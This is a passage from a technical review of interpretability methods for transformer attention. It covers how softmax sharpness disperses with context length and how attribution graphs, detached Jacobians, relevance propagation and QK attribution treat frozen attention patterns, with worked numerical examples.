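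A close match with average-hard attention is weak evidence for trusting frozen patterns. The models tested are old, and *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth* found that smaller models were more saturated than larger ones, so the results may not carry over to current models. The match also doesn't show that heads are nearly one-hot, since uniform attention over many tokens counts as a match.

### Longer contexts spread the weight

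A head that is near-one-hot on a short text may be diffuse on a long one, because the same lead in score gives the top token less weight when there are more tokens. Any single other token would still need the same rise in score to overtake it. But if the top token leads each of the others by 11.5, a small rise in all their scores reduces its weight about 25 times as fast among 100,000 tokens as among 1,000.

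Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give the proof, mentioned earlier, that attention over a whole context must eventually lose its sharpness. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\tau} .$$

The main step is to show that a single bound on $\delta$ holds for all lengths. A model with a finite vocabulary has a finite set of possible input vectors. Continuous MLP layers map bounded inputs to bounded outputs, and attention only averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the range of its inputs. Queries, keys and scores therefore stay bounded at every depth. Heads restricted to a window of recent tokens are exempt because the number of tokens they compare does not grow.

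The researchers also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The head focused sharply on the largest item at the sizes used in training, but its weights became more even as the sets grew. A pattern recorded at the training sizes would have made the mechanism look much more reliable than it was on larger sets.

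#### Score spreads in Gemma

Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ in two language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Average spread | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.69 ± 2.05 | 2.28 | 14.78 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.82 ± 2.61 | 0.09 | 32.74 |

These spreads limit how concentrated a head can be. With 4,000 tokens to attend to and a spread of 5.69, the top weight can be at most 0.07. A weight of 0.3 requires a spread of at least 7.4, and a weight of 0.99 requires at least 12.9. Both spreads are within the measured range, but 12.9 is far above the average in either model, so near-one-hot attention over the whole file was probably uncommon. Destinations near the start of the file have fewer tokens to attend to, so they can concentrate with smaller spreads.

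This seems to conflict with the first-token weights above 0.3 that Gu and colleagues found in nearly every head of LLaMA3-8B, but the results may be compatible because the models and texts differ, and high weights are easier to reach in shorter texts. Either way, a label such as "near-one-hot" needs to come with the model and the text length.

Veličković and colleagues suggest that spreads stay moderate because noise in the training data tends to keep parameters from growing very large, and because the gradient that would push the other scores further down vanishes once a head is sharp. They also plotted the entropy of Gemma 2B's first-layer heads on prompts asking for the largest number in a list, and found that the heads became less sharp as the lists got longer. Raw entropy overstates this effect somewhat, because the maximum entropy, $\log n$, also rises with the number of tokens $n$.

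#### Temperature and other remedies

Several researchers have tried to keep attention sharp by changing the temperature. Setting it to zero in a trained model would guarantee sharpness, but on large inputs the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and the head would then put all its attention on that item. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature by an amount that depends on the entropy of the head's pattern. Without retraining, this raised the small model's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. They call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

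Another option is to lower the temperature in proportion to $1/\log n$. Yang and colleagues cite two experiments in which this helped models handle longer inputs. *Learning to Focus* (2025) computes each layer's temperature from the average of that layer's inputs and keeps it within a fixed range, because performance suffers when it drifts too far. Outside language modeling, *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) describes models that predict a number from a set of items. When the items are very similar, softmax gives them nearly equal weights, so the paper's method lowers the temperature for those sets.

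If the softmax temperature depends on the input, a frozen pattern also leaves out the effect of temperature changes. A patch that lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.8 increases every margin between the scaled scores by a quarter. This changes the tokens' weights but not their order, even if the patch leaves the raw scores unchanged. The weights would barely change in a near-one-hot or perfectly uniform head, but could shift noticeably in a head with moderate differences between its scores.

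Changing the normalizer is a more radical remedy. *SEMA* (2025) extends the dispersion argument to a broader family of normalized attention functions. It concludes that differential attention, which subtracts one softmax pattern from another, also disperses, and it cites some evidence that linear attention disperses faster than softmax. Veličković and colleagues point out that unnormalized attention, such as sigmoid attention, avoids dispersion but makes it harder to rank items against each other.

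### Bounding the leftover weight in a proof

Softmax gives every unmasked token some weight, so any guarantee about a head has to account for even the tokens that receive very little. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of these models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

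The QK side gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of the number at the destination, and the OV side copies whatever receives weight. Each number scores about 1.236 higher than the next smaller one on average, so it gets about 3.44 times the weight. If the input is 63, 62, 62 and 62, the largest number gets a weight of only about 0.53. If the 62s are replaced with 60s, its weight rises to about 0.93. The same head is nearly split on the first input and fairly concentrated on the second, so a pattern recorded on the second would understate how much the smaller numbers can matter.

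Checking every possible input means running the model on $64^4$ sequences, about 17 million. Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof that only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one at the destination and one other. If the model is correct on all the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also correct on sequences that mix more numbers.

The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the order of the tokens. The correct answer has a higher logit than a wrong answer if the difference between the two logits is positive. Multiplying this difference by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, keeps its sign and gives a sum with a separate term for each token. For a mixed sequence, this sum is an average of the sums for sequences that each repeat just one of its smaller numbers, so it is positive if all of those sums are.

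This method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. The bound is below the true accuracy partly because the proof has to assume the worst about the order of the tokens. Even shorter proofs grouped all numbers far enough below the largest and assumed that the leftover weight went to the most harmful of them. The best of these guaranteed only about 70%. For models that read 20 numbers, where testing every input is infeasible, the longer method still guaranteed 88.4% on average and took less than two minutes.

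Worst-case bounds become less useful as errors pass through more steps. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the scores separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. A bound like $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ would probably also become trivial in a deep model, because limits on score changes grow from layer to layer, and once $\varepsilon$ reaches 6, the bound allows more than 99% of the weight to move. For a particular patch in a large model, recomputing the pattern is the more practical check.

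## Attribution methods that treat attention as constant

Recomputing the attention pattern works well for a single patch, but an attribution method has to divide an output among thousands or millions of internal components, and rerunning the model for each one is usually too slow. Most of these methods use derivatives instead, and many freeze attention by putting a stop-gradient on the attention weights. This doesn't change the model's output. The derivative passes through the values but not through the attention weights to the queries and keys, so it keeps the OV-side term and drops the QK-side term.

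In the running example, the values are 1, 0 and −1 and the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so each score is its value plus 1. Suppose one number per source token sets both its value and its score. A common attribution rule, gradient times input, multiplies each number by the derivative of the output with respect to it. The table compares this rule, with and without a stop-gradient on the attention weights, to the actual drop in the output when the number is set to zero and the softmax is recomputed.

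| Source token | With stop-gradient | Ordinary gradient | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.948 | 0.731 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.090 | 0.052 | −0.001 |
| Sum | 0.575 | 1.000 | 0.730 |

With the stop-gradient, the contributions add up to the head's output of 0.575, because the output is linear in the values once the weights are constant. With the ordinary gradient, they add up to far too much. But even when the sum is correct, the individual contributions can still be wrong. Setting the third number to zero removes a negative value, which raises the output, but it also raises the token's score, which takes weight from the first token. The two effects almost cancel, and neither method predicts this.

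### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges give the linear effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Like Ge and colleagues, they replace the MLP layers with transcoders, so that paths between features don't have to pass through the MLPs' nonlinear functions. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $f^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

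$$f^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

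When the transcoder replaces the MLPs and attention runs normally, the research model's most likely next token stays the same on about half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues also build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt, which adds the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators. This model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, but the researchers note that it may still use different mechanisms.

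#### The edge formula

Let $f_s$ be the activation of a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$, and let $t$ be a target feature at a later layer $\ell_t$. The edge between them is

$$E_{s\to t} = f_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, e_t .$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector that the target feature uses to read the residual stream. $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian between these two points in the stream, with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs prevents double counting, since the graph already represents the MLPs by their features.

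If we ignore normalization, $J_\ell$ is a sum over paths like those in the frozen two-layer model. Each step through a head multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and its only path to the target runs through one head with an attention weight of 0.6. If the source's vector has a dot product of 1.5 with $e_t$ after passing through the OV matrix, the edge is $2 \times 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.8$.

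The target's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU, is the dot product of $e_t$ with the residual stream. That stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the outputs of the attention heads. Each MLP output is a sum of the vectors that features write, plus the reconstruction error. Each frozen head's output is a fixed linear function of earlier residual streams, which divide into the same kinds of parts. Repeating this back to the first layer leaves only embeddings, feature vectors and errors, each multiplied by constants. Apart from any fixed biases, the pre-activation is therefore the sum of the incoming edges:

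$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s\to t} .$$

If the target in the example also has edges of 0.3 from an embedding and −0.1 from an error, its pre-activation is 2.0. With an ordinary Jacobian, the edges would generally not sum to the pre-activation, for the same reason that the ordinary gradients in the table sum to 1.000.

The same edge can also give a wrong prediction for an intervention. If the source's activation falls from 2 to 1, the graph predicts that the target's pre-activation falls by 0.9. But if the change also lowers the head's weight on the source from 0.6 to 0.3, the source's contribution falls from 1.8 to 0.45, a drop of 1.35. This figure ignores what the head moves from other tokens when its attention shifts to them.

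One backward pass computes all the edges into a target node. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by only 20%. The pruning uses absolute values, so an edge with weight −3 counts as much as one with weight 3.

#### A graph for an acronym

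For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters in the right positions, and from those features to others that promote "DAG". When the researchers inhibited the features for one of these words, the features for its initial also weakened.

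The word "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph. The prompt already contains the word's initial, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. A small contribution in the graph is therefore weak evidence that a token doesn't matter. On some prompts, including multiple-choice questions, leaving out these effects on attention hides the most important step.

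#### What the faithfulness tests measure

To see whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions, the researchers switched off features one at a time and measured how much later features changed. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This is decent evidence that the graphs show which features affect which, given the attention patterns. The experiments provide little evidence about attention, because the researchers held the patterns fixed. They also acknowledge that a direct edge is nearly certain to pass the test under these conditions, so the test is mainly informative about whether the predicted effects continue through several features.

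In another test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting changes in whole activation vectors at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4 (0 means a perfect match). The discrepancies compounded over the following layers. The directions of the changes became gradually less similar, and their sizes could differ greatly, especially with larger transcoders.

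According to a footnote in the appendix, the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model. These figures therefore measure error from the transcoder and the frozen normalization, but not any error from freezing attention. The agreement would probably be lower if the original model could recompute its patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes the errors in size. Suppose a residual stream vector has length 10, normalization divides it by its length, and a perturbation adds a perpendicular vector of length 30. With the denominator frozen at 10, the normalized vector changes by 3. Recomputing the denominator gives about 31.6, and the normalized vector changes by only 1.17. The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Freezing the denominator can therefore overstate a perturbation's effect by more than a factor of two while getting its direction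 roughly right, which fits the pattern they found.

#### Explaining a probe instead of a token

An attribution graph can have a target other than a next-token logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the score of a linear probe as the target. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from the residual stream. Its score is a dot product between the residual stream and a fixed direction, so the same method can divide it among features.

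The paper tests whether the two kinds of graph find different features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing those that appeared only in the token's graph left the score at 101.8 but changed the token every time. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so the method does not always find the features that a probe depends on.

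### Detached Jacobians

Attribution graphs divide a computation into many small steps. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the paper on equivalent linear mappings discussed above, goes straight from the input embeddings to the model's final output vector. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, calls its stop-gradient operation "detach", and Golden calls the resulting matrix the detached Jacobian. For input embeddings $x_1^*, \dots, x_n^*$, the model's output is

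$$y^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^* .$$

Each token has its own matrix $J_i^+$. The matrix multiplies only that token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 × 3,072.

The formula works because each nonlinear operation in these models multiplies a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. Normalization multiplies a vector by one over its standard deviation. Attention multiplies the values by the attention pattern. The MLP layers in the Llama models multiply a nonlinear function of their input by a linear one, and Golden detaches the nonlinear function. The linear layers must also have no biases, because multiplying by a matrix cannot add a constant.

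The formula reproduces the output up to rounding error, but multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings does not. In the running example, the detached derivatives are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying them by the inputs and summing gives exactly the output, 0.575. The ordinary derivatives are 0.948, 0.104 and −0.052, and the same calculation gives 1.000.

The ordinary derivatives predict the output more accurately for a nearby input. Raising the first number from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 0.672. The ordinary derivative predicts 0.670, and the detached one predicts 0.642. As with any frozen pattern, the match holds only at the recorded input, which Golden acknowledges.

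The method comes from work on bias-free image-denoising networks built with ReLU functions, which output either their input or zero. In these networks, a small change to the input usually leaves every ReLU in the same state, so one matrix gives both the exact output and the correct response to small changes. Attention weights, however, vary continuously with the scores, so calling a transformer "locally linear" in the same sense can mislead.

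An exact match at one input is also a weak requirement, since many different matrices can send the same vector to the same output. For example, a function that multiplies $x_1 = 2$ by $x_2 = 3$ can be made linear by freezing either input. Freezing $x_1$ gives $2x_2$, and freezing $x_2$ gives $3x_1$. Both equal 6, but the first assigns the whole output to $x_2$ and the second assigns it to $x_1$. The same choice arises in the Llama MLP layers, and reconstruction error can't be used to decide which option is better.

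The contents of the matrices are more informative than the fact that they reproduce the output. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden splits each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and finds that a few pairs dominate. The strongest output directions correspond to possible next words, such as "most" and "one". The input directions often correspond to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", although others have no clear connection to it. This suggests that the model turns the embeddings into a prediction in a simple way once the attention patterns are given, but it doesn't show how complicated it was to compute those patterns.

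### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older family of methods, first developed to explain image classifiers. It starts with the model's output, such as the logit of the predicted token, and passes this value backward through the layers as relevance. Each component divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. A central principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer should add up to the same total.

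Attention can break this principle. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) explains that a head's inputs affect its output both directly and through the attention weights, and that these two effects can be correlated. Ali and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to fix this by treating the weights as constants. In the table at the start of this section, the ordinary gradients assign 0.424 too much, which is exactly the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights. Holding the weights constant removes this surplus.

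However, a method can conserve relevance and still assign it to the wrong components. When attention weights are held constant, a token that matters only because it draws attention away from others, such as the second token in the running example, receives no relevance.

#### Rules for the other nonlinear parts

LRP needs a rule for every nonlinear operation, and most of the rules for transformers amount to a stop-gradient:

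| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Treat the denominator as constant |
| Activation function | Write it as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as constant |
| Attention | Treat the weights as constant |
| Product of two input-dependent terms | Halve the gradient |

The last of these, the half-rule, halves the gradient through a product of two inputs, which avoids choosing one to freeze. For the product of 2 and 3, gradient times input gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$, twice the true output. Halving the gradient assigns 3 to each input, for the correct total of 6.

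AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the half-rule to attention as well, so some relevance reaches the queries and keys. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as halving the gradient where the weights multiply the values, leaving the softmax derivative unchanged, and halving the gradient again where queries multiply keys. In the running example, these rules assign 0.288 to the values and 0.212 to the scores. The total is 0.500 instead of 0.575, so the unmodified softmax derivative does not conserve relevance exactly. However, the method can give credit for attracting attention.

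#### RelP and its treatment of attention

RelP brings these rules to activation patching. It modifies attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient instead of a new run. If a component has the activation $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on another prompt, attribution patching estimates the effect of swapping them as

$$(n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n} ,$$

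where $L$ measures the model's output. RelP replaces the gradient with the coefficient that the LRP rules give. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every component.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on indirect object identification, where a model reads text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to" and should predict "Mary". They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives each estimate's correlation with activation patching for four of the eight models. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

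| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP is much better for the residual stream and, in most models, for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, it is better in seven of the eight models, but usually only slightly.

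The paper lists constant attention among its rules for transformers, but according to its appendix, the experiments did not use that rule for any model. The improvement came from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates, while the gradient still passed through the softmax as usual. The results therefore show that stop-gradients can make attribution more accurate, but not that applying one to the attention pattern does.

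The researchers also used RelP to find the features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuits it found were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs. Integrated gradients needed ten steps for this, so RelP took considerably less computation.

#### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

Arora and colleagues define RelP as holding attention weights constant and call the version that does not RelP+QK. By these definitions, the experiments in the original RelP paper used RelP+QK, so comparing "RelP" results across papers requires checking which version each one used.

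Their comparison uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of models and tasks. An attribution method ranks a model's components by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from another input. If $L_k$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers with $k$ components kept, the faithfulness is

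$$\frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0} ,$$

and the score is the area under this curve as the share of components grows. The heads that remain compute their output from the altered activations, so their patterns can change too. A method with constant attention is thus judged by effects that include the QK side, although its own estimates leave them out.

Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns the ranking by training instead of deriving it from fixed rules. It scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the next best entry scored 1.95. Of the methods they tested themselves, they count AttnLRP as strong, and its ranking was similar to theirs. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax, so a method can do this and still do well on the benchmark. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from the learned one mainly for MLP layers and hardly at all for attention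 heads, which suggests that the treatment of attention was not their main problem.

The scores need careful interpretation because faithfulness can exceed 1, which can offset poor results elsewhere. This happens when a partial circuit separates the two answers more strongly than the full model does. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25. When Arora and colleagues used a different measure that rewards small circuits, integrated gradients scored close to their method or slightly above it, depending on the type of component.

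### Value-path decompositions

The same linear function can also run forward. Suppose a researcher splits each residual stream vector into parts, $x_j = \sum_m x_j^{(m)}$, for example one part for each input token. With a frozen pattern, a head processes each part separately:

$$h_i = \sum_m \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j^{(m)} \Big) .$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of part $m$, and the contributions add up to the head's output. DePass (2025) carries such parts through the whole model in one pass, holding the attention weights and MLP activations fixed. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes (2024) also divide each head's output by source token. The method works back from the prediction and keeps only the terms that contribute most, producing a graph of the main routes between tokens.

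Forward and backward methods suit different questions. A backward pass divides one output among all the components before it, while a forward decomposition follows a chosen set of parts to every later position and layer. If both use the same constants, they assign the same contribution to a given part for a given output, since they evaluate the same linear function in a different order. Running the decomposition forward therefore does not recover how queries and keys determine the attention pattern.

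## Explaining attention scores by pairs of query and key features

A frozen attention pattern leaves out why a head attended where it did, and sometimes that reason is most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku in which their attribution graphs miss it. The first is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, but it omits the fact that the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could already explain this kind of induction in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might be a step backward.

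In the second example, the prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". If the model had answered "C", a similar graph could have traced "C" to "C", so the graph doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. But they act by changing where later heads attend, and the graph has no edges for that effect.

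### Expanding a score into pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with a method called QK attribution. An attention score is linear in each of the two residual stream vectors it is computed from, so splitting both vectors into parts turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of parts.

The parts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large learned dictionary. Let $f_m$ be the activations of the features at the destination $i$, and $g_n$ those at the source $j$. With $d_m$ for the dictionary's feature vectors, $b$ for its constant bias and $e$ for the part it fails to reconstruct,

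$$x_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n g_n d_n + b + e_j .$$

Write $B(u, v) = u^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v / \sqrt{d_k}$ for the score that a head gives to a destination vector $u$ and a source vector $v$. Multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m g_n B(d_m, d_n) + \sum_m f_m B(d_m, b) + \sum_n g_n B(b, d_n) + B(b,b) + \text{error terms},$$

where the error terms are all those that contain $e_i$ or $e_j$. The expansion is exact if the head has no normalization in front of it. Otherwise, researchers first freeze the normalization denominator.

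The idea predates its use in attribution graphs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) splits attention scores into dot products between dictionary features, and Ge and colleagues used such pairs in their graphs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) emphasizes that $B(d_m, d_n)$ depends only on the weights of the model and the dictionary. This value describes how a head would respond to a pair of features on any prompt, and the activations determine how much the pair matters on a given prompt.

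Another prompt from Kamath and colleagues mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". The destination is the second "Mary" and the source is "Sue". The table uses features that the researchers found, but its numbers are invented.

| | Key feature: token after "Mary" (activation 1) | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
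| Query feature: "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Query feature: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 1) | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

If the bias terms add 0.4 and the error terms subtract 0.3, the score is 5.0. Removing a query feature lowers the score by the sum of its row, and removing a key feature lowers it by the sum of its column. For example, removing the "Mary" feature from the query lowers the score by 3.6, and removing the "token after 'Mary'" feature from the key lowers it by 2.8. Removing both lowers it by only 3.4, because both sums include the 3.0 term for that pair.

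The largest terms lie on the diagonal, as they did in Haiku, where Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the cross terms. The head therefore combines at least two independent matches, one on the word "Mary" and one on names of relatives. If there were only one match, the rows of the table would be multiples of each other.

If we ignore normalization, a term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias is the same for every source token, so it cancels in the softmax however large it is. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature varies between source tokens, which gives the head a constant preference for some of them. In the "Mary Sue" example, the query-side bias interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the destination token is.

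### What the expansion leaves unexplained

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 features on each side, a single score has 10,000 feature pairs, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 scores per head. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by the size of their contribution and read the top of the list. This works well when a few pairs dominate. But 10,000 pairs that contribute 0.0003 each would not appear near the top, and together they add 3 to the score, which makes the token's weight about 20 times as large relative to the others.

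The coefficients don't depend on the prompt, so one can also compute them in advance. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary that several layers can share, to do this for a head, and finds one pair of features that interacts much more strongly than any other. But for a dictionary of 10 million features, each head would have 100 trillion coefficients. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trains separate dictionaries for queries and keys, and a mask that removes most of the pairs. The reasoning is that most pairs interact slightly without being related, and that this noise hardly affects the pattern after the softmax.

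A dictionary that looks fairly accurate on single vectors can leave much of an attention score unexplained, because errors on the query and key sides compound. Suppose a score comes from one match and the dictionary captures 80% of the relevant component at each token. Pairs of features then account for only 64% of the score, and the other 36% comes from terms with an error on at least one side.

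Position causes a different problem in the many models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The coefficient for a pair of features then depends on the distance between the tokens. For example, if two features line up perfectly in one plane of the query–key space, a relative rotation of 60° halves that plane's contribution. Researchers can still expand the score for a given pair of tokens, and Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to all common kinds of attention. But the explanation must now include the distance, which is not a feature in either token's residual stream.

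Finally, the attention weight on a source also depends on the scores of other sources. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) finds a possible distractor, a key that would draw attention away, for most of the simple source–destination patterns it examines.

### Head loadings

Even a prompt of 20 tokens has 210 query–key pairs for every head, so researchers need a way to choose which scores to expand. Kamath and colleagues start from an edge in the attribution graph and calculate how much each head contributes to it. For a source feature with activation $f_s$ and vector $d_s$ at position $j$, and a target feature with activation $f_t$ and vector $d_t$ at position $i$, the loading of head $h$ is

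$$f_s f_t\, \big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, a^h_{ij} .$$

Suppose the two features have activations of 2 and 1.5. One head has an attention weight of 0.5, and its OV side connects the features with a strength of 0.8, so its loading is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A second head has a weight of 0.9 but a strength of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.27. The second head attends more to the source but contributes much less to this edge, so the first head's score is the one to explain.

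The formula uses the recorded attention weight, so this step is still a frozen-pattern analysis. It identifies heads that moved something relevant, but a head that helped by attending elsewhere, and so didn't interfere, does not have a large loading.

Head loadings are easy to compute only when an edge crosses a single attention layer. In a graph built on transcoders, an edge can span many layers, and it then combines all the routes through their heads. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, as in Elhage and colleagues' count of paths.

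Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. They call this "checkpointing". Several heads can still contribute to the same edge in parallel, but their loadings add up, and no edge passes through a chain of heads.

Residual stream dictionaries do not provide a linear description of each MLP, as the transcoders in the earlier graphs did. Edges through an MLP are now computed from its gradient at the recorded input, so they may be hard to interpret or apply only to that prompt. The researchers also tried keeping the transcoders and using two kinds of dictionary for the attention layers. In both cases, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

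### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

#### Induction

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the features that promote "Sally". The QK attributions suggest that these heads combine two rules, one that favors any name and one that favors names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second rule, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token. They did this only where the heads compute their scores and left the values unchanged, so the intervention could affect the answer only by changing attention. The model then stopped performing induction and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate.

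The feature on "Sally" depends on information from the preceding "Aunt", which another small group of heads carries by attending from "Sally" to "Aunt" and writing a "last token was Aunt" feature. The largest terms in these heads' scores pair "first name" features at the destination with "title before a name" features at the source, whereas textbook accounts describe such heads as attending one position back. These feature pairs are an incomplete explanation because the analysis ignored position. If the text mentioned several relatives with titles, each name should attend to the nearest title, and content features alone would not distinguish between the titles.

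#### Antonyms

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est* (French for "The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The earlier attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but did not show why the reversal happened. Kamath and colleagues find that a limited group of heads carries these edges. Query-side features for the idea of an opposite and key-side features for adjectives contribute to these heads' attention scores.

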